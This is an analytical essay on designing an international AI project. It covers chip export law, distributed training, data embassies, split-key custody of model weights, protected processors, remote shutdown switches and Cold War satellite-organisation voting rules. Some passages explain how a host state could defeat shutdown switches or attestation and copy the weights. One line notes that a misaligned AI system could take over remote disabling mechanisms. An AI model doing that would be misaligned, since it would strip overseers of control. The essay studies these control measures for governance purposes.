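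The board did not believe that the Authority could defend its plants against the state where they were located. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it would be "little more than a token". The board relied instead on spreading plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance, and the charter would probably need a systematic plan for this. If one nation seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs, so "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage".

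The board claimed only that the others need not fall behind after a seizure, not that the aggressor would gain nothing from it. It also expected a seizure to be an unmistakable warning, after which the others could take countermeasures, alone or together.

The balance would also have taken years to achieve. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that atomic facilities would remain in the United States throughout the transition, and that the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down. Soviet leaders could read this assurance too, and they rejected the amended plan that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations. China would face the same risk if an AI project began with American data centres and promised to build Chinese ones later.

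Frontier data centres most resemble uranium separation plants in their physical features. Both are large, fixed sites that use a lot of electricity, and no international guard could hold either against the host country's army. In both cases, putting similar plants in other countries is better protection than guards.

It is weaker in other respects. The Authority would have owned every dangerous plant, whereas companies own AI chips all over the world. A rough balance was probably enough for atomic weapons, because a country with a few bombs can deter one with many, but an advantage in AI may keep growing as a country runs more copies of a model. A state that seized a reactor would also have needed time to make bombs, whereas the model might already be running in a data centre when a state seized it.

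Seized compute would lose its value faster than seized plutonium because it goes out of date. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site that held the record when its host seized it would have a quarter of the record capacity 20 months later. The other members could overtake the host if they still had chips and a model, and had 20 months in which to do it.

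### What spreading out costs

Developers usually prefer to train a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results. The common way to split training between distant sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data, and the sites combine their results before the next step.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through the example of a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each training step would take about five seconds of computing, and exchanging data between sites would take less than a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150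 billion for the servers.

For training across an ocean, cable capacity is a bigger obstacle than distance. A signal crosses 12,000 kilometres of fibre in about 60 milliseconds, which the timetable could probably absorb. But Epoch AI's design needs six petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. A project that trained this way across the Pacific would have to lay dozens of new cables.

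Newer methods need much less traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a system in which each site trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program collects one fragment of the model at a time from the sites that are ready, merges the changes and sends the result back. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. The team found that models trained this way performed about as well as models trained normally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test on a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, which used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training. If Epoch AI's example could cut bandwidth by the same factor, it would need about 25 terabits per second, which a single cable like MAREA could carry. Whether it could is very uncertain,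 because the Google team's real experiments used thousands of chips and its results for millions of chips are simulations.

With this method, the other sites keep training when one fails, so a host could not stop the run just by pulling out. But whoever controlled the syncer could ignore a rival's contributions or withhold the merged model from it. Each training site would also hold a full copy of the weights, which makes custody harder.

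The industry is moving towards clusters that span several sites, though not uniformly. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link regions. Meta, however, credits its Muse models to one gigawatt-scale supercluster, described in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI expects companies to choose single campuses up to about a gigawatt and to spread out only beyond 10 gigawatts.

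Higher electricity prices outside the United States would add little each year compared with the cost of building the project. Running a gigawatt for a year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs about $88 million. If a 10-gigawatt project used the allied layout and paid ten cents more per kilowatt-hour for the five gigawatts outside the United States, it would pay about $4.4 billion more a year, less than 2% of what the data centres and servers cost to build. In the balanced layout, if Chinese power cost about as much as American power, only the two gigawatts in third states would cost more, adding about $1.8 billion a year.

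Construction time is the more serious problem. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months. Developers avoid this wait by generating power on site, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than a gigawatt that way. In the allied layout, each of the eight allies would need 625 megawatts, which is similar to the individual American sites Epoch AI describes but more than a tenth of all the electricity New Zealand uses. A few allies would therefore probably host most of the group's half. In the balanced layout, each great power would need four gigawatts. China already has transmission lines that can carry more than ten, so it would be more likely to run short of chips than of power.

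The project could be spread across large sites without becoming harder to monitor. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* notes that compute is easy to track in a few huge data centres, or in many large ones linked by a dedicated fibre network. Monitoring would be much harder if developers could train frontier models over the ordinary internet on thousands of scattered computers.

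### Export law follows the chips

Moving the data centres to neutral ground would protect them from the leading state's police but not from its control over supplies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. The United States also applies its export law to many chips made abroad through a rule on foreign products that rely on American technology.

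Since 19 November 2026, American law has also covered the use of many of these chips after delivery, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop buyers from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips remotely in third countries.

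The threshold is low for a joint project. BIS measures chips by total processing performance, which combines the speed of their calculations with the number of bits in each. The threshold is 12 million, and an Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach it. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example has 3.7 million newer chips. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so a project could not avoid the rule by spreading its chips over many small sites.

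The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in a neutral country that bought its chips for European customers could need an American licence to start serving Chinese customers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Foreign manufacturers also cannot avoid the rule by building a few American chips into a larger machine, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

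The US Bureau of Industry and Security added a general licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. Hausenloy and colleagues would place their proposed consortium, MAGIC, somewhere neutral such as Singapore. An American cloud company could equip a data centre there without a licence, but an international organisation like MAGIC would probably need one.

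It is less clear how the rule would treat a joint project. An intergovernmental body with its seat in Geneva is not a Chinese company, even if China is a member. But the rule would cover the project if it served Chinese companies. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would almost certainly do so, because it would merge an American developer with a Chinese one.

Another American rule conflicts with the proposed equal split. The Federal Register (2026) sets out January 2026 licence conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. Shipments of each chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. China could therefore get no more than one-third of the two countries' combined supply of each chip.

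Washington could license a joint project or exempt it. But governments can usually suspend the licences they grant, so China would want the exemption written into a statute or treaty, and as many chips as possible delivered before it closed its own programme. China could also fill its share with Chinese-made chips. This would remove most of the American leverage, though China would need more chips and more electricity to reach the same performance.

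The supply chain also gives other countries some leverage over the United States. In Forethought's proposal, allies could press Washington to accept an international project by threatening to withhold chips or the most advanced lithography machines, or to supply China instead. The same threats could help deter a seizure later. China also has leverage, since it refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths and has restricted exports of both.

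All these threats work slowly, however, because chips already in a data centre keep running when deliveries stop. A shortage in the second year would not much worry a host that expected to win a decisive advantage within six months. It would worry a host that expected a long contest, so supply leverage is most credible if AI progress turns out to be gradual.

### Embassies for servers

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under legal protections like those of an embassy. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, set up the first in Luxembourg so that its government could keep working if it lost its data centres at home. According to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, it can run the state's most critical services as well as store backups.

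The two countries signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* in June 2017. It gives the server rooms much the same immunities as CERN's premises, including the bar on entry by local officials, although it presumes Estonia's approval for entry in a fire or similar emergency. The data have the status of Estonian state archives. Luxembourg must give the rooms the same protection as its own.

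Other states have taken up the idea. Monaco agreed terms with Luxembourg for an "e-embassy" in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract foreign data embassies. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would let data centres on Saudi soil host a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

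A joint project could use the same arrangement for compute in third states. In the balanced layout, for example, the United States and China could each own ten of the 20 third-state units as embassy property. Each would then have a legal claim to particular machines, which is stronger than a share in a common pool.

Lawyers and critics disagree about how much such a claim is worth. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham argues that a state can use international law and technology to exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its territory. In Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, Nighat Nighat calls the model a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control. She notes that Saudi Arabia's plans rely on American chips, cloud platforms and software, and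 that drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026.

The sceptic's argument is stronger for frontier AI. Luxembourg has little reason to want Estonia's land registry, but many states would want a frontier model. The host could also cut the power without entering the room. Either party can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, which is ample time to move government records but perhaps not to rebuild gigawatts of computing capacity elsewhere.

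Immunity could make the project less trustworthy. Rules that keep out Luxembourg's police could also keep out inspectors from other members, so a Chinese or American data embassy would be a convenient place for secret work. A joint project would need an agreement that bars the host's officials but admits the project's own inspectors, ideally at short notice.

### Hidden access and joint inspection

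A rival with the computers on its own territory might still worry that the supplier had built in a hidden way to copy data, slow the machines down or disable them on command. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator published no proof, but its concern was not far-fetched, because American legislators had recently proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location.

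Buildings can be compromised too. The United States halted work on its new Moscow embassy in 1985 after finding Soviet listening devices in the structure, and later rebuilt the top floors with American workers and materials. In 2018, *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had financed and built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. If one member builds a data centre for the others, the others would be wise to monitor the construction from the start.

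Joint inspectors could count the chips, compare the electricity use with the declared work, trace every cable that leaves the building and check that each machine runs the agreed version of its control software. They could also take apart a random sample of chips, which would probably expose widespread tampering but could easily miss a few well-placed devices. Assuming the test never misses an alteration, a sample of 300 chips would reveal tampering about 95% of the time if 1% of a large stock had been altered, but only about 3% of the time if ten chips in 100,000 had been altered.

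The test itself is the weaker step. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors while leaving the visible wiring intact. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but this requires opening the chip. A flaw in the original design would be even harder to recognise, because every chip would have it and inspectors would have no clean one for comparison. American export checks would not solve this. The January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory to test chips bound for China before they leave the United States, but to confirm that their capabilities match the licence application, not to look for back doors.

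Since inspectors cannot prove that a chip has no hidden functions, the project would have to limit what such a function could do. A data centre used only for inference could have a few low-bandwidth connections to the outside, with equipment from both rivals checking the traffic on each. This would make it harder for a hidden function to receive a command or send out the model's weights. Sites that train a model together need much more bandwidth between them, so they would be harder to isolate this way.

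## Who holds the model weights and who can shut the system down

A state that seizes a data centre gains much less if it cannot run the project's model there. MacAskill's draft for Forethought therefore splits control of the weights among the nine founding members and gives them all shutdown switches. The weights would be split only "if technically feasible", which is a major caveat.

### Splitting a key

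The weights of a frontier model take up perhaps a few terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The project would encrypt them with a key, a secret number up to 78 digits long, without which the file would be useless. Threshold custody means splitting the key among several holders so that a fixed number of them must agree before they can recover it. MacAskill suggests doing this with secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

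Shamir's method uses a fact from school geometry. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. In general, t points determine a polynomial whose highest power is t − 1. To split a key among n holders so that any t of them can recover it, the project would do the following:

1. Choose a polynomial whose highest power is t − 1. Its constant term is the key, and its other coefficients are random.
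2. Give each holder one point on the curve, at x = 1 for holder 1, x = 2 for holder 2, and so on.
3. Destroy the polynomial and the original key.
4. When t holders agree, combine their points to work out the curve, and read off its value at x = 0, which is the key.

Suppose the key is 9 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. With random coefficients 4 and 2, the polynomial is 9 + 4x + 2x². The five holders receive the remainders left when its values at x = 1 to 5 are divided by a prime number, here 31. These remainders are 15, 25, 8, 26 and 17. For a parabola, the value at x = 0 equals three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. Holders 1, 2 and 3 therefore compute 45 − 75 + 8 = −22, and adding 31 gives the key, 9.

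Two holders who pool their points learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have, because each possible key from 0 to 30 matches exactly one curve through those points.

Whoever creates the key could keep a secret copy. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that firms that look after cryptocurrency already use related methods to split their signing keys this way, and never put the keys back together.

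### Nine founders and no rival

Forethought's plan has nine founders and requires two-thirds of them, or six, to agree. If each founder holds one key, this is a serious constraint on the United States, at least on paper. It would need five partners to unlock the weights, whatever its share of the votes, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders could unlock them without it.

It does much less for China, because the United States and its allies would hold all six keys. In a confrontation over Taiwan, those governments might well agree with one another.

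The blocking share is the smallest number of keys that can prevent a decision. It equals n − t + 1, which is 4 here, because if four founders refuse, only five remain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar rule for states that jointly control AI chips. They expect every major state to demand a veto, since the others could otherwise collude against it. (They put the blocking share at n − t, which is one too few.)

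Adding four Chinese keys to the founders' nine would not give China a veto under a two-thirds rule, because the threshold would rise to nine of 13, which the founders could still reach without China. China would need five keys, which would raise the threshold to ten of 14 and leave the founders one short. It would be simpler for the project to divide the key into two parts, both required, then give one to China and share the other among the founders as before.

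A Chinese veto would make deadlock much more likely. Suppose unlocking the weights requires approval from at least six of the nine founders, and each founder independently agrees to 90% of requests. About one request in 120 then fails. If China must also agree, and does so 80% of the time, about one in five fails. If Russia also has a veto and uses it as often, more than a third fail. Real refusals would probably cluster in crises, when the members most needed a decision.

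If a war or an accident destroyed China's part of the key, nobody could unlock the weights again, just as if China had permanently refused. Giving someone else a spare would let them supply China's part without its consent. China could reduce the risk of loss by splitting its part among several Chinese sites.

Veto holders also need to know what they are approving. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the details a government needs to judge a training run under shared control may be commercially sensitive. It adds that shared control spreads power in one sense but gives an enormous amount of it to each veto holder.

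### The model must be readable to run

The main weakness of split keys is that an ordinary AI chip cannot calculate with encrypted weights. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers normally sit unencrypted in the machine's memory during inference, and the operator or someone with physical access can read them there. If six founders agreed to run the model for medical research, the state hosting the machines could copy the weights during that work and would never need the keys again.

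The weights change at every step of training, so the company that trains the model must handle them in readable form for months. Splitting the decryption key among several parties therefore protects only a finished model in storage, which no one can use until it is decrypted.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties, in principle, run a model together while each holds only a fragment of the secret data. However, Allen and colleagues report that a leading system takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of seven billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours, and frontier models are far larger. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also calls purely cryptographic ways of checking AI work "egregiously expensive".

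### Protected processors and what they can prove

The practical alternative is a protected processor, or trusted execution environment. It shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever controls it. It also offers remote attestation, a signed report of what the chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with this key. A government in another country can then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of the program the members approved.

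A joint project could combine this with split keys. Each founder would send its share only to a chip with a satisfactory report, so the full key would exist only inside protected memory. The approved program would have no command for exporting the weights. The host state would supply the building and the electricity, but its software could not read the model.

This protection now slows AI work only modestly on a single machine. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without it on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. When they configured it well, it slowed inference by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues had noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that AI chips did not yet support such protection for work shared between several of them. However, frontier training needs many thousands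 of chips, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They also did not test whether the protection keeps attackers out.

Allen and colleagues explain that designers built these protections against hostile software, and that the versions in today's servers gave up some resistance to physical attack to protect more memory at low cost. Attackers with physical access have defeated such protections. A cloud customer can accept this risk if it trusts the cloud company to guard the building. In a joint project, the police and army of the host state, the party a rival is worried about, would control access to the building.

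Attestation also depends on the manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that the design does not stop a spy agency and a manufacturer from colluding to produce a valid report for a fake machine. If that machine joined the project's network, it could request the founders' key shares and would appear to qualify for them, though the collusion would not necessarily let the agency or manufacturer read a genuine machine that was already running. Nvidia and Intel, which made the processors that Asad and Grunseid tested, are both American, and China would remember that the CIA secretly owned the encryption company Crypto AG for decades.

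Some newer systems tie the report to evidence that the chip is a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. Inspectors from rival states could then live on site and check that nobody opened or replaced the registered machines. With these checks, protected processors would make it much harder for a host to steal the model secretly. They would offer less protection against a host that expelled the inspectors and kept the machines. The other members would know at once and could withhold their key shares, but any machine still running would contain the weights.

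### Shutdown switches

A shutdown switch is a device or procedure that lets a member stop a data centre it does not host. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, four of which include some kind of kill switch. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from one point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that outsiders could probably confirm the shutdown from the site's power use or heat. It recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computers so that a shutdown does not interrupt unrelated work.

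After a seizure, however, the operator would take orders from the host, so a foreign member would need a remote switch. A host can easily block a signal to stop by cutting the line beforehand or rewiring the power supply afterwards. A better switch would let the chips run only while they keep receiving signed permission, so that cutting the line would stop them.

How long each permission lasts determines how long a host could use what it had seized. If permissions last three months, a host that acts the day after a renewal has almost three months of full use, which might be enough if AI is advancing quickly. If they last an hour, a broken cable could stop the project by blocking renewal.

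Each additional shutdown switch raises the chance of stopping the project by mistake. If each of nine founders has a 1% chance per year of triggering its switch in error, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown is nearly 9% a year. Requiring two founders to act together would cut this to below 0.4%, but no state could then stop a seizure alone. If China held one switch under that rule, it would have to persuade an American ally to use another.

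A member whose national programme had fallen behind could halt the joint project to gain time, using a technical alarm as a pretext. Sastry and colleagues also warn that malicious outsiders or a misaligned AI system could take over a mechanism for disabling chips remotely.

A host might also treat a shutdown as an attack, particularly if its hospitals and banks depended on the model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states will find the leverage it creates unacceptable. MacAskill suspects that the US government would not accept his switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the equity shares in his draft, the eight allies together could destroy 15% of the chips, leaving the other 85% running.

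Sastry and colleagues compare shared control of training to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which are a precedent for a lock that a host cannot open. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting these locks to weapons it kept in Europe, partly to prevent the host countries from using the weapons. The locks had to hold only until American forces recovered or destroyed the weapons, and a host that took a bomb would have gained only one weapon.

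A host that takes the weights can make as many copies as it likes. A shutdown switch stops the chips it is connected to but cannot erase copies stored elsewhere. The host could run one of those copies on chips belonging to its own companies, which would not be connected to any founder's switch.

### Chips that obey only a quorum

Petrie and colleagues propose building the encryption keys and shutdown switches into the AI hardware, in a design they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would control everything going in and out. The guarantee processor would encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could also destroy the AI chip. States could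 set the device to accept new rules only if a quorum signed them, and to require several governments' approval for a large training run.

The enclosure guards against the physical attacks that ordinary protected processors do not withstand. For states that distrust each other's manufacturers, Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, and Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

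They also try to prevent deadlock. In their basic scheme, a small group of major states must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, but a majority of the group can extend it if the states cannot agree on new rules. Without that option, one state could disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips would have an especially strong reason to do this.

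States could also abuse the power to extend the rules. In a group of three, two states could extract concessions from the third by refusing an extension. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could sign strict new ones in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

The enclosure would have to be almost perfect to protect weights. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would have to compromise many chips to break rules on training, but perhaps only one to extract a powerful model.

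Neither shared cryptographic control of training runs nor off-switches built into chips are ready for use. In April 2026, Ansari rated shared control "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and noted that no prototype existed. Ansari rated off-switches one grade higher, among the ideas that still need research and development. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development once a manufacturer starts work. If one started at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between about September 2030 and November 2034. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker, but those parts might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

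*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. A host that had copied the weights could run them on those chips, so the new chips would protect a rival only if the weights had never been on a less secure machine.

### One holder, split keys or full copies

The table compares the main ways of holding the weights, assuming that the leading state hosts some of the machines and that the project uses today's protected processors.

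| Who holds the weights | What the leading state could do alone | What the rival keeps after a break-up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state | Use the model as it likes | Nothing | Rival must rely on a promise |
| Nine founders with split keys | Copy the model while it runs | Nothing | Allies can act together |
| Founders and rival with split keys | Copy the model while it runs | A veto over stored copies | Deadlock |
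| Every great power, with full copies | Use its own copy | A working model | Theft |

Giving the weights to a single holder makes them easiest to guard and avoids deadlock, but it gives a rival no protection. Splitting the decryption key among several holders is better if the rival has a veto, though a veto only lets it stop others from using the model. If the project broke up after the United States had copied the weights from a running machine, the United States could use the model without China's part of the key, while China could not decrypt the weights with that part alone.

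A full copy of the weights is worth more to a rival because nobody can take it back. Goldstein and Salib's proposed laboratory comes closest to giving each side a copy, since it would develop an American and a Chinese version from one base model. If the host country seized the laboratory, it could still gain chips and staff, but not a model that the other side lacked. The rival would need enough computing power to use its copy. It would also need each new model as soon as the leading state had it, because last year's weights might be of little use in a fast race.

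Each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. If each copy has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, holding five copies raises the chance of at least one theft that year to almost 23%. A holder could also pass its copy to an ally or remove the safeguards, and the other members might never find out.

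The increase may be smaller than this suggests, because the great powers, probably the most capable thieves, would no longer need to steal the model. Smaller states, criminals and disloyal employees would still want it, and they could target the least secure of the five sites.

Petrie and colleagues propose a compromise they call controlled deployment. China would receive a sealed copy of the model on its own flexHEG devices. It could use the model privately, and the developer could not withdraw it, but China could not extract the weights, alter the model or pass it on. Once secure enough devices existed, this would give a rival much of the benefit of a full copy with less risk of theft. China would also have to make sure its permission to run the model never expired. If the devices needed regular renewals from Washington, the United States could shut down China's copy by withholding them.

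## Membership and voting rules

Keys and switches give members a way to refuse, but members would settle most of a project's business by voting, including which company trains the model, when to release it and who may join. The best evidence on how much votes matter to a rival comes from communications satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out of one international satellite organisation in 1964 but joined another, with very different rules, in 1979.

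### What Moscow turned down

Intelsat's founders distributed votes by expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. Americans made the most international calls, and the formula also counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share. According to *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified CIA memorandum, the United States had 61% of the votes. The Soviet Union would have had 0.5% if it had accepted its invitation to join in 1964.

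Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the CIA's figure of 61% fits the agreement better. Later members could together hold at most 17%, and each founder's share would shrink in proportion to make room. Reducing 61% by 17% gives 50.6%, almost exactly the guaranteed American minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports.

On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European state had to agree. If a dispute over satellites, budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so Europe could only delay these decisions. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

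These safeguards would have given the Soviet Union almost no protection. The other members held 39% of the vote, so opponents needed more than 26.5% to keep the supporters among them below 12.5%. A Soviet delegation would have needed about 26 of those percentage points to come from America's allies.

Within a month of the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, the US government had decided to negotiate outside the United Nations. It expected developing countries to demand one vote per state and feared that the Soviet Union would stall.

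The CIA lists three Soviet objections to Intelsat, the main one being the weighted votes. The Soviets also disliked Intelsat's aim of a single global commercial system, which they saw as hostile to networks such as their own Molniya satellites. Their third objection was that only members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) could join, which excluded East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China.

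China could raise versions of all three objections against MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would have a majority, and members would need the project's permission for their own large training runs. Moscow complained that Intelsat's rules excluded governments it recognised. Beijing would instead worry that the draft invites Taiwan, whose government it does not recognise, to join as "Chinese Taipei".

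Intelsat's *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969), the papers of the conference that began to renegotiate the agreement, lists two statements by a Soviet observer. It also shows that a majority of Intelsat's governing committee wanted to keep the ITU condition, while a substantial minority wanted to admit every state. The American delegation proposed that amendments should need the consent of two-thirds of the member states, including states with 80% of the investment. Any state with more than a fifth of the investment, most obviously the United States, could then have blocked an amendment alone.

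The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used the system. They also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. The CIA thought that the assembly's powers were mostly advisory and that the Board of Governors, where votes still depended on investment and use, made the real decisions.

### One vote each, and one state with rockets

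The Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik, its alternative to Intelsat, to other socialist states in April 1967. It took a draft agreement to a UN conference in Vienna in August 1968, the same month it invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the draft's sponsors. The participating states signed the agreement in November 1971. By May 1972, Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, and Intelsat had 83.

Each Intersputnik member had one vote on the governing board. Downing explains in *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication* that the board tried for unanimity but could decide by a two-thirds majority. A member that objected in writing did not have to comply with the decision. On paper, these rules were far more equal than Intelsat's and protected small states from decisions they opposed.

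But only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. If the other eight members had voted for an extra satellite over the Indian Ocean and Moscow had voted against, the motion would have passed eight to one. Moscow could then have filed its objection, and no other member had a rocket to launch the satellite. A majority can stop an organisation from acting, but it cannot make a member supply something that only that member has.

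The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union would set all major policy, whatever the voting rule. It also noted that the headquarters were in Moscow and expected the director general to be a Soviet official. Downing reports that outside experts disagreed with each other at the time. Von Kries, a West German critic, predicted lasting dependence on the Soviet Union, and the Soviet lawyer Vereshchetin replied that the director general answered to a multinational board. Downing found neither argument conclusive, but he doubted that states which dominate a field usually lose that dominance inside an international organisation.

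The smaller members did get cheap service in return. The Soviet Union paid for the satellites, and in 1981 the first ten minutes of a television link cost 990 gold francs through Intersputnik, compared with 2,500 through Intelsat. Low prices may be a good reason for Mongolia to join an organisation it cannot influence, but they are a much weaker reason for a great power to do so.

In an AI project, the equivalent of the rockets is the data centres, the chips and the engineers who can train a frontier model. If all of these were American, China could hold half the votes and still be in roughly Czechoslovakia's position. It could perhaps stop the project from releasing a model, but it could not make anyone train the next one or stop the host from running a copy elsewhere. Votes are therefore worth most to a rival that also controls some of the machines.

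Moscow did not have to join Intelsat to use its satellites. In a revised agreement on the Washington–Moscow hot line, each side agreed to build a ground station that worked with the other's satellites. The drafters ensured that the Soviet Union would not have to deal formally with Intelsat. By 1972, Soviet officials were also asking about commercial use of the spare capacity. The CIA described this as a shift from open hostility to a wish for limited accommodation, although Moscow still objected to American power within the organisation.

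### What Moscow accepted

Inmarsat, the International Maritime Satellite Organization, provided satellite links for ships. Its founding treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976), opened for signature in London in September 1976. The Soviet Union accepted it on 13 March 1979, and China signed on 13 July, three days before it took effect.

Votes in Inmarsat's council were weighted by investment, so Moscow gave up its demand for one vote per state in the body that ran the system. But the American share was only about one and a half times the Soviet one, whereas in Intelsat it would have been 122 times as large. An annex to Inmarsat's operating agreement gives initial shares of 17% to the United States, 12% to Britain, 11% to the Soviet Union with its Byelorussian and Ukrainian republics, 9.5% to Norway and 8.45% to Japan. The shares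 listed in the annex add up to 101.45%, and scaling them to 100% gives the United States about 16.8% and the Soviet Union about 10.8%. Downing gives later stakes of 23% for the United States and 14% for the Soviet Union.

Three rules limited what any one state could do:

- **The voting cap.** No member could normally cast more than 25% of the votes. A member with a larger investment could offer the excess to others, and if nobody took it, the member kept the extra votes. If it chose not to offer the excess, the treaty divided the extra votes equally among the other council members.
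- **The double majority.** The council had 22 seats, 18 for the largest investors and four for members that the assembly elected with an eye to geography and the interests of developing countries. If the council could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance needed more than half of the representatives, who also had to hold at least two-thirds of the votes.
- **The peaceful-purposes clause.** The organisation had to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes". The treaty does not define the phrase. It gave Moscow grounds for complaint if Inmarsat took on military work, though a similar clause would be much harder to apply to an AI model that can plan a hospital's deliveries or an army's.

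The Soviet Union also had some leverage before it joined. The treaty could take effect only when states with 95% of the initial shares had accepted it, and it would lapse if this took more than three years. The Soviet Union's share was nearly 11%, so it could have kept the treaty from taking effect unless other members took over that share.

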